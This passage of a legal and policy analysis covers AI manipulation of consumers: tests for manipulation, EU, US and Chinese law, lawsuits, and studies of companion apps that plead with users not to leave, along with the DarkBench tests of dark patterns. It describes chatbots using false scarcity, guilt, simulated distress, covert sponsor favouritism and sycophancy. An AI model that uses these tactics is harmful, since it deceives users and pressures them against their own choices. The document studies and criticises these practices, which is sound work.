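A prohibition that required all four elements would be very narrow, because a firm could escape it by defeating any one of them. The elements are more useful as an auditor's checklist. The incentive is the most useful item, because an auditor can examine a firm's training set-up before the product has hurt anyone.

### Harm, loyalty and lists

A drafter could draw the line based only on outcomes, without a theory of how influence works, by forbidding influence that leaves people worse off. Barnhill partly takes this approach in an earlier definition that Sunstein discusses, under which manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways typically not in their self-interest. Sunstein objects that manipulation doesn't always cause harm, since a salesman can manipulate you into buying a car that you end up loving.

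An outcome test leaves harmless selling alone, and European law relies on it by requiring significant harm. But it usually works only after the harm has happened. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so a developer that wants to check a model before release has to look at its behaviour as well. They add that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, which a per-person threshold would miss. For products that compete for attention, Carroll and colleagues suggest letting users set the standard by asking how much time they would want to spend on the service next month, but the platform would have an interest in ignoring the answer.

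Another approach bases the line on the relationship between the AI and the user. Lawyers and financial advisers may owe their clients a duty of loyalty, meaning they must not put their own interests, or those of someone who pays them, ahead of the client's. A similar duty for AI would forbid an assistant that presents itself as the user's adviser from tilting its advice toward a sponsor. Sunstein doesn't propose such a duty, but he provides much of the argument for it because he thinks the ethics of influence depend on roles. A job applicant may try to charm an employer, and everyone knows that a car company wants to sell cars. But someone who used behavioural science to get her friends to do what she wanted would violate the friendship, because friendship isn't supposed to be a means to an end. Companion products are sold as friends, so it would be fair for regulators to hold their makers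 to the standard of that role.

A duty of loyalty would also prohibit some conduct that isn't manipulative. A shop clerk who openly recommends only the shop's own brand manipulates nobody, but an adviser who did the same would be disloyal. Firms could also avoid the duty by describing a product as a sales assistant in its terms of service, so a rule would have to depend on how the product presents itself to users in conversation.

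The simplest approach is to ban a list of techniques. El-Sayed and colleagues group AI persuasion techniques into six mechanisms, ranked by their risk of process harm. They meant the list to help developers decide what to work on first, but it could serve as a draft ban.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming to be human, faking expertise | Higher |
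| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fearmongering, gaslighting, threats, pressure to conform, empty guarantees | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Simulated feelings, a human name or face, saying "I" | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing with whatever the user thinks, claiming to depend on the user | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, decoy options, a misleading first price, leaving out relevant facts | Intermediate |
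| Personalisation | Adapting to the user's views, mood or personality | Lower |

Personalisation ranks lowest because giving someone a true reason that suits them does not wrong them. It is good advice to tell a hurried traveller that the train is faster and an environmentally minded one that it is cleaner. But knowing that someone is anxious also makes it easier to frighten them.

Anyone with transcripts can apply much of a list like this, and firms know in advance what to avoid. But the list would make a poor statute as it stands, because it includes politeness and the word "I", and El-Sayed and colleagues say that it is incomplete and its ranking inexact. Many of the listed techniques are wrong only in some circumstances. "Most customers choose this plan" is useful information if it's true, and a promised reward is not deceptive if the firm delivers it. A good list would therefore ban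 only false claims about popularity or stock. It would also need a general definition of manipulation, since a model trained to increase sales may find a technique that nobody thought to list.

### Five cases

Five examples show where the tests come apart:

- A maker of headphones advertises them with accurate results from an independent test.
- A shopping assistant whose sponsor sells headphones mentions real drawbacks of rival models and stays silent about equal drawbacks in the sponsor's.
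- A sales chatbot tells a customer that only two pairs are left, when the warehouse holds hundreds.
- A companion chatbot answers "goodnight" by begging the user not to leave it alone.
- A health agency shows smokers a frightening picture of a diseased lung with accurate figures on the risk.

The table applies each criterion to these cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences, because the scholars who proposed the criteria did not judge these exact cases.

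| Test | Ad with data | Warnings about rivals only | False scarcity | Pleading companion | Anti-smoking message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear; no on Noggle's version |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the user misses what is going on | No |
| Too little deliberation | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | Possibly, but perhaps justified |
| Indifference to reasons | Depends why the firm chose data | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the firm only wants more time | Depends why the agency chose fear |
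| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm together | No | Only if buyers lose by it | Only if buyers lose by it | Doubtful, as the plea is open | No |
| Harm to the person | Only if the purchase hurts the buyer | Only if the buyer ends up worse off | Only if the buyer ends up worse off | Only if staying hurts the user | No |
| Disloyalty | No | Yes | No, if the customer knows it's a seller | Yes | No |
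| Banned techniques | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the list bans all appeals to fear |

False scarcity is the easiest case because it counts as manipulation under every test that looks at the method, and an ordinary rule against lying would also prohibit it. The duty of loyalty doesn't cover it because customers don't expect loyalty from a seller, which is a good reason not to rely on that duty alone.

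The selective warnings matter more, because every statement in them is true. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes that really happened. A rule that only required accuracy would allow both. To prohibit the shopping assistant's warnings, a rule has to cover what the assistant leaves out, or require it to treat the sponsor's products and the rivals' alike.

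The tests disagree most about the companion chatbot's plea for the user to stay. If manipulation has to be hidden, the plea may be acceptable, since the user can see what the chatbot is doing. Under the bypassing test it is manipulative, because the chatbot uses guilt and simulated feelings to override the user's decision to stop. The bypassing test gives the better answer here, for Barnhill's reason. The user's sympathy is working normally, but the distress that triggers it is false. The hiddenness test could also count the plea as manipulative, because the user doesn't know that the firm benefits from the extra minutes. But then a line of small print disclosing this would make the begging acceptable, which is hard to believe.

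The anti-smoking message shows the opposite risk, of forbidding too much. Carroll and colleagues note that graphic images of this kind may give smokers no new information, yet are not clearly manipulative. Noggle's version handles the case best because its test is whether the fear fits the danger. A ban on "appeals to fear" without that qualification would forbid the health agency's message and a chatbot's accurate warning about a dangerous mix of medicines.

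Under Klenk's indifference test, the headphone maker's entirely factual advertisement is manipulative if the maker would have replaced the data with a jingle had jingles sold better. Klenk can accept this because he doesn't think calling something manipulative condemns it, but few legislators would want to defend such an odd result.

### Which tests need to know intent

Intent is essential to Klenk's test and is one of the four elements that Carroll and colleagues describe. Sunstein also requires an intentional manipulator, although he uses an objective standard for how much room people had to deliberate. With a chatbot, it isn't obvious whose intent should count. The model's intent is hard to establish, but there is evidence of the firm's in its instructions to the model, its training objective and the results of the experiments that decided which version it released. *Types of Social Influence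 and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking at non-accidental influence, a broader category than intended influence that can include recommender systems and generative AI. A firm that tests a hundred wordings on its customers and keeps the one that sells most has produced non-accidental influence, even if nobody at the firm knows why it works.

A consumer group or other outsider can use ordinary accounts to check a product against a list of manipulative techniques. Testers can say goodnight to a companion a hundred times and count the replies that plead with them to stay. They can also ask an assistant for the drawbacks of both a sponsored product and its rivals, then compare the answers with independent reviews. To show that scarcity is false, they need stock figures, or at least a record of the same "two left" claim over several weeks. None of these tests requires evidence of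 anyone's intentions. The general bypassing test needs the same material, plus a judgement about whether the tactic impaired the user's decision-making.

The other tests are harder for an outsider to apply. Testing for hidden influence requires finding out what users understood, and Carroll and colleagues note that asking people whether a system influenced them makes them more likely to say yes. Testing loyalty requires knowing the product's role, which anyone can see, and who pays for its recommendations, which usually only the firm knows. Testing for harm requires following users over time and comparing them with people who didn't use the product. Klenk's test and the search for incentives require the training records, so they suit an auditor with the power to demand those records.

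The best starting point for a general rule is the 2024 wording of the bypassing test, which doesn't require proof of intent. A specific list of banned techniques would then settle most everyday cases. Products that act as advisers or friends should also be subject to some duty of loyalty to their users, because that duty covers both the selective warnings and the pleading without requiring much argument about psychology. Evidence of intent, hiddenness and actual harm can still help decide how serious a breach is.

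### The objection from ordinary advertising

An advertiser could reasonably object that definitions like these, if they became law, would make much of modern marketing illegal. Perfume ads don't offer reasons. Sunstein's own example is a car ad in which a sleek couple steps out of the car on the way to a glamorous party. The ad appeals to associations and hardly engages deliberation. It would also fail Klenk's test, because its makers didn't choose the couple to show buyers reasons for wanting the car.

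Sunstein largely accepts the description. In advertising, he writes, "manipulation is the coin of the realm". But he doesn't think the law should stop it, since it is everywhere, it often does little harm, and the burden of policing it would generally far outweigh the benefit. He thinks the ethical objection is stronger when manipulators serve their own interests and when they succeed in getting around people's deliberation. Nearly all advertising meets the first condition, so the second has to distinguish the glamorous couple from the overdraft campaign. A viewer can recognise the couple as advertising and still compare prices. A false statement about stock is harder to recover from, because the customer takes it as fact and reasons from it.

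Convention also matters. People have had generations to learn what a television commercial is, and they discount it. They have no such habit with an assistant that both answers their questions about medicines and recommends headphones. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a chatbot has persuasive advantages over a poster. It adjusts its tactics to each reply, it can work in small steps over long conversations, and no human reviews most of what it writes. Regulators can test a poster by asking how a reasonable person would read it. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that this test does not work for a message aimed at one person at one moment.

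A drafter can therefore keep the definition without banning the perfume ad. The general test defines manipulation, and the ban can be limited to conduct that people can't easily discount, such as false claims, selective advice from something that poses as neutral, and emotional pressure from something that poses as a friend. This tolerates some manipulation, as Barnhill and Sunstein would probably both acknowledge. Sunstein also thinks advertisers have their own reasons for restraint. According to MediaPost's *Cass Sunstein to Advertisers*, a trade-press commentary, he warns them that tactics that erode deliberate choice endanger consumer trust and regulators' goodwill. But that risk restrains only firms whose customers notice the tactics.

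## What the law already forbids

Sellers have little reason to give up a tactic their customers never notice unless the law makes them. As of December 2026, the European Union explicitly bans manipulative AI, but only where serious harm is likely, while its older consumer law covers much more of ordinary selling. The United States relies on general rules against deceptive and unfair trade, along with a few state laws on companion chatbots. China has rules for chatbots that behave like people.

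### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has prohibited a short list of practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation and Article 5(1)(b) with the exploitation of vulnerable people. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both bans apply to the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, and to the deployer, which uses it. A shop that rents its chatbot from a developer is therefore responsible for how it uses the chatbot.

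The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains how to read the two bans. The guidelines are not binding, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out. The guidelines call for reading the bans narrowly because the fines are high, which favours sellers in doubtful cases. To apply Article 5(1)(a), an authority must find a forbidden technique, a distorted decision and significant harm, with a plausible causal link between them.

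Forbidden techniques may be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. The guidelines also list misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. The shopping assistant that mentions only the drawbacks of rival products comes close to this. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or weaknesses in ways that undermine free choice, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information.

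The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the European Commission reads it more loosely in its guidelines. A system can break the rule if it learned manipulation from its training data or by gaming human feedback, even if nobody intended it to. A firm has a better defence than lack of intent if the manipulation was incidental and the firm had taken suitable precautions. A similar defence covers a chatbot's accidental falsehoods, provided that the developer has warned users and the chatbot isn't meant for a sensitive field such as health. The guidelines also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist.

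A technique distorts a person's decision when it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed choice and they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The guidelines borrow from consumer law here. An authority doesn't need to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, only that the technique was likely to affect an average member of the group it reached. The guidelines also cite an EU Court of Justice ruling that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way.

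The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI doesn't cover most commercial persuasion because it requires significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities weigh its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale and duration, and how vulnerable the affected people are. But the effect on each individual must be material and significant. If an assistant persuades a million people to overpay by €10 each, its operator gains €10 million and probably doesn't violate the ban.

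The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) that the significant-harm requirement often excludes psychological harm. The guidelines do include such harm, so the difficulty is probably proving it. Krook (2025) accepts that the Act covers harms that build up over time but doubts that it will prevent those caused by prolonged conversation with a chatbot. It would be hard to show that a companion product, and not the loneliness that led someone to it, caused a slow decline.

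Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require a forbidden technique. It prohibits an AI system from exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Several of the guidelines' examples are commercial:

- a system that aims deceptive personalised offers at older people
- a therapy chatbot that steers people with cognitive disabilities toward expensive medical products
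- an algorithm that picks out people in poor postcodes for advertisements for predatory loans

Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities. A lonely adult who is neither old, disabled nor poor has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

### What the Commission counts as lawful persuasion

The guidelines place "lawful persuasion" outside the ban. As DLA Piper (2025) summarises them, a system may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it explains its objectives and how it works. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, should lower the risk of manipulation.

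The Commission does not consider personalised advertising manipulative in itself, but it becomes a problem when the advertiser uses techniques that subvert people's autonomy or exploits their vulnerabilities. A perfume ad is therefore not manipulative just because an AI system chose the model and the music for each viewer.

The guidelines also allow a firm to give a companion product human-like features and the ability to respond to emotions to make it more engaging, as long as the firm avoids other manipulative or deceptive practices that are likely to cause serious harm. But they treat a game as exploiting age if it analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

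Many practices fall between lawful persuasion and what Article 5 prohibits. An assistant that conceals its sponsor falls outside lawful persuasion because it doesn't explain its objectives, but Article 5 doesn't prohibit it if the harm to each buyer is small. The same applies to a companion that begs its user not to log off, unless somebody can show that the extra hours did serious damage.

The European Commission also expects developers of general-purpose chatbots, before release, to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts with business customers. If a customer abuses the model anyway, the developer's legal position depends on how foreseeable the abuse was and what the developer did to prevent it.

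### Manipulation in the general-purpose AI code

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they do so by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always examine. OpenAI's governance framework, which includes an exploratory treatment of manipulation, is one response to the code.

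The code's definition concentrates on influence over large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, especially over several turns of conversation. It is aimed more at elections than at shopping. Even so, a developer that measures its model's effect on beliefs to comply with the code will learn something about how well the model can sell. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

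### Consumer law covers more selling

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, in force across the EU since the 2000s, matters more than Article 5 to an ordinary seller. It forbids misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive practices, including undue influence, when they are likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. It does not require significant harm, so a small overpayment is enough.

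Hiding the commercial purpose of a message can count as a misleading omission. The directive also blacklists practices that are unfair in every case, with no need to show any effect on buyers. These include false claims that an offer will last only a very short time, and undisclosed paid placement in search results. For coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine under national law must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned.

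BEUC considers the directive weak on AI companions. The directive covers consumers' economic decisions, and a user who stays another hour hasn't bought anything. EU authorities now accept that continuing to use a service is also an economic decision, but the directive still doesn't cover the emotional harm itself.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, forbids platforms to use dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free choice. The rule applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it normally does not cover a retailer's chatbot on the retailer's own site. It also does not apply to practices already covered by the consumer directive or the GDPR.

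The Act can apply to engagement design on the platforms it covers. In July 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram may be breaking the Act with features such as endless feeds, videos that start by themselves, alerts and recommendations tailored to each user, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

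### Two EU proposals that are not yet law

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the consumer directive and apply directly in every member state. The change from a directive to a regulation would let the Commission itself enforce the rules in large cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the Act enters into force.

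Article 10 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the dark-pattern ban to every trader with an online interface. The proposal's blacklist would contain 52 practices, ten of them dark patterns such as false scarcity, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The Commission could add dark patterns to the list without a new law, which would help with new tactics. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome that power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

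The proposal would also restrict how firms keep users engaged and subscribed. Where a firm could foresee that its design would encourage compulsive or excessive use, users would be able to switch off certain features, including those that simulate personal relationships. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* notes that a firm's own experiments may be enough to establish foreseeability, since a feature that staff refined to increase time spent had a predictable effect. Repeatedly asking a departing subscriber to reconsider would be illegal in every case, including when a chatbot handles the cancellation.

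The proposal is more lenient towards advertisers. It prohibits profiling for ads when the profiling uses sensitive data, such as health data, or when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on advertising does not include one.

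Companion products for minors would mostly fall under another proposal, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026. Article 14 would require providers of companions and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, considers this focus on the relationship's design new, because the AI Act's ban depends on distorted behaviour and harm. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider can test for a harm that may take months to appear. Regulators would still have to predict the harm under the proposal, though they would not have to prove it in court.

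### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" acts in commerce.

A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or actual loss. A false claim of scarcity easily meets this test, whether a copywriter or a model wrote it.

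Unfairness is harder to establish. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, so the test is broader than Article 5 for financial harm. It is narrower for emotional harm, which will not ordinarily make a practice unfair under the FTC's 1980 policy statement. A company whose chatbot pleads with users to stay would also argue that anyone can avoid the injury by closing the app. The FTC could answer that the plea is meant to make closing the app difficult.

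FTC staff have applied these ideas to chatbots. Fenwick's *The FTC's Five Don'ts for Companies Using AI Chatbots* reports that the agency's business guidance tells firms not to insert ads into a chat without making clear that they are paid content, and not to use people's relationships with bots for commercial manipulation. For example, a chatbot can persuade a consumer who has grown attached to it to buy more services. The guidance shows how staff read section 5 but creates no new duty.

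The FTC's case over Amazon Prime shows how much a specific statute helps. The agency sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon signed people up for Prime without proper consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. Employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. The FTC relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires online sellers to disclose subscription terms clearly, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

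Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. Of that, $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds. A first breach of section 5 alone usually brings no civil penalty, so the statute on subscriptions made the large payment possible. A chatbot that argues at length with a customer who wants to cancel could break the same statute. The FTC had written a broader cancellation rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025.

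### How far the First Amendment protects selling

American lawmakers have less freedom than European ones because the First Amendment protects advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected a New York ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities and set out a four-part test for limits on commercial speech:

1. The speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading. If it fails here, it has no protection.
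2. The government must have a substantial interest in limiting it.
3. The limit must directly advance that interest.
4. The limit must not be more extensive than necessary.

A ban on false claims passes at the first step of the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech. A cap on how persuasive a sales chatbot may be would have to pass the other three steps, and *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) would weigh against it. Vermont had restricted drug companies' use of prescription records to market to doctors. The Court held that the fact that a state "finds expression too persuasive does not permit it to quiet the speech".

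Since *Zauderer* (1985), courts have generally let governments require advertisers to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, such as who paid for a recommendation.

*Central Hudson* doesn't settle how the First Amendment applies to companion products. Its test covers speech that proposes a sale, and a chatbot's plea that it will be lonely doesn't propose one. If a court treats the plea as fully protected speech, a ban on it would have to pass a much stricter test. If the court treats the chatbot as a product with a design flaw, the First Amendment may hardly matter.

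### State laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours as it continues, and must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds protections for users the operator knows are minors. The operator must remind those users every three hours to take a break and must take measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage more use. The legislature dropped that provision, the part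 that dealt most directly with engagement revenue.

Neither law covers ordinary customer service bots, but an older California statute does apply to sales. Since 2019, it has prohibited using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something online. The statute doesn't limit how aggressively a bot can sell if the bot discloses that it is a bot.

Two other states address commercial manipulation more directly. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to label any advertisement in a conversation and disclose the sponsor, and it forbids suppliers to use what a user says to choose or tailor the ads. Washington's House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, forbids companion operators to use manipulative engagement techniques on minors. Its examples include feigning distress when a child tries to leave and asking for purchases to keep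 the relationship going.

### China's rules on human-like chatbots

China's interim measures on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, so they cover AI companions but not plain shopping assistants. Providers may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and they may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

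In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, circulated a draft rule that was unusually direct about business aims. It barred providers from adopting the design goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or inducing addiction. It also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy exit that the service could not block. A companion chatbot that pleads with a user to stay at bedtime would break such a rule even if no one could prove harm. The ban on design goals would also give inspectors a reason to examine the training objective.

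### Cases against companion and engagement products

Regulators and families have mostly used older, more general laws. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American firm that makes the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had no valid legal basis for processing the data, gave users inadequate privacy information and lacked effective age checks. A company can fix all three faults without changing its app's emotional design.

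In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions, including how they earn money from engagement and how they measure harm to children. Such an order is not an accusation of lawbreaking, and the results can take years. The FTC began a similar study of social media and video services in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

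Private suits moved faster. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for minors. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so the case produced no appeals ruling for later courts to follow. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies that same month under state consumer law.

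The main suits against Meta concern its social networks. In 2023 dozens of states sued, alleging that the company designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people hooked and misled the public about the risks. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer law in a case about child safety, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said their products had addicted her as a child. Meta said it would appeal. The Los Angeles plaintiff challenged the products' design, not the content users had posted. A lawyer could make the same argument against an AI companion that makes users feel guilty when they say goodbye.

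### An assistant that covertly favours a sponsor

In the earlier example, an assistant sponsored by a headphone maker truthfully mentions only the rivals' faults. The table gives the likely result under each main law if the assistant also hides the payment and presents itself as a neutral adviser, though no court has ruled on these exact facts.

| Law | Does it forbid the hidden payment? | Highest penalty |
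|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably not for headphones, because the harm to each buyer is small | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU consumer directive | Yes, if it is likely to change what an average consumer buys | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, in coordinated cases |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes on an online platform, which must label ads and name who paid | 6% of worldwide turnover |
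| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Yes, for any trader | 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases |
| US FTC Act, section 5 | Yes, as a deceptive omission | Usually an order to stop, with penalties for later breaches |
| California SB 243 and New York's companion law | No, neither deals with advertising | None for this conduct |

Under the AI Act, the same persuasion technique can be legal for one product and prohibited for another. If the sponsor sells high-interest loans or an unproven treatment, one bad purchase can do significant harm. A developer that wants to stay clear of Article 5 should therefore look first at what its business customers sell.

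The consumer directive might apply even without evidence about shoppers' decisions, because its blacklist forbids undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's answer to "which headphones should I buy?" counts as search results, but the shopper uses it in much the same way. In the United States, the First Amendment would not protect the operator, because it does not cover misleading commercial speech.

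If the sponsor's product appears in a conversation with an AI companion, the shopper may be even less alert to it. Figueroa (2026) concedes that such advertising looks marginal beside suicides and other serious incidents, but warns that it could make the commercial use of emotional interfaces seem normal. Of the state laws above, only Utah's requires a label, and only for mental health chatbots. Elsewhere in the country, such advertising is left to the FTC and general state consumer laws.

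If the firm now adds a clear label, "Sponsored by the maker", it probably satisfies the FTC's concern about hidden ads and the EU's rule on paid ranking. But the assistant can still describe the rivals' faults and leave out the sponsor's. An authority in Europe or America could call this a misleading omission if the missing fact matters to the shopper's choice and the assistant still claims to compare products fairly. To prove it, the authority would need to know what the assistant tells thousands of shoppers about each product, and whether it leaves out more faults when the maker is a sponsor.

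## Testing products that earn from time and attachment

An auditor can check a shopping assistant's claims against stock records and independent reviews. Companion products are harder to test because they make few factual claims and the firm sells the conversation itself. If users chat for two hours a day, the firm can always say they enjoy it, which is often true. But engagement figures, like sales figures, don't show whether a user stays because she likes the character or because it makes her feel guilty about leaving.

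The best place to look for the difference between a product people like and one that manipulates them is the point where a user tries to stop. If people like the product, the firm can let them go when they want to, and they will come back. If the firm relies on a manipulative tactic, sessions get shorter when it removes the tactic, and users don't miss the time they no longer spend.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

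De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In records from two public chatbots and an earlier experiment, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell such as "gtg", and the share was over half in the longest conversations. So firms get a clear signal that a user is about to leave, most often from their most engaged users.

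The researchers then audited six popular companion apps, with 200 goodbyes on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people marked the replies that used emotional manipulation to keep the user there. PolyBuzz did this in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, while Flourish never did. The average across the first five apps was 37.4%.

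Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six with no paid extras. That suggests revenue matters, but revenue can't be the whole explanation, because Chai carried ads as PolyBuzz and Talkie did, and its rate was less than a quarter of theirs. On some of these apps users write the characters, so a plea may come from a user's script rather than from the firm. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, from developers' instructions or from neither. They also tested only new accounts or fresh conversations, so the audit covers the apps' default behaviour and not how they treat long-term users.

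### What the tactics did to users

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

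| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed afterwards (seconds) | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Restrains the user, as in "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 48 |
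| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective was a reply that promised "one more thing", after which participants sent an average of 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 in the control group. The paper's headline claim that manipulation raises engagement up to 14 times depends on that very low baseline. The added time was 82 seconds, which is small for one user but adds up to about 23,000 hours over a million goodbyes.

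Curiosity explained why the "one more thing" reply kept people chatting, and anger explained much of the extra typing after the other tactics, as people told the chatbot off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% had answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot as they left. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chat, and participants expected no more enjoyment from staying than the control group did.

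The column on quitting is the most worrying for a regulator. Replies that used restraint or neediness annoyed people, who said they would quit and warn others. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest and left their intention to quit no higher than a neutral goodbye did, although participants rated it as more manipulative. A firm that dropped only the tactics that made users angry would keep the one that prolonged conversations most.

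These experiments tested paid participants who had no attachment to the app. They said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and many had nothing else to do for the next ten minutes. The figures on quitting come from people who had read a short exchange, not from people who had spent an evening using the app.

### Benchmarks of the underlying models

Companion apps usually run on general language models, so tests of those models might help an auditor. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six dark patterns. Three language models judged the answers. "User retention" averaged 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Sycophancy, meaning dishonest agreement with the user, averaged 13% and ranged from 1% to 32%.

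Kran and colleagues used "user retention" to mean a chatbot trying to befriend the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what it is. The label is misleading here because they didn't test whether a model delays a user who is leaving. The prompts were adversarial, so 77% isn't a rate for ordinary conversations. The models also ran without the hidden instructions that a firm adds to its product.

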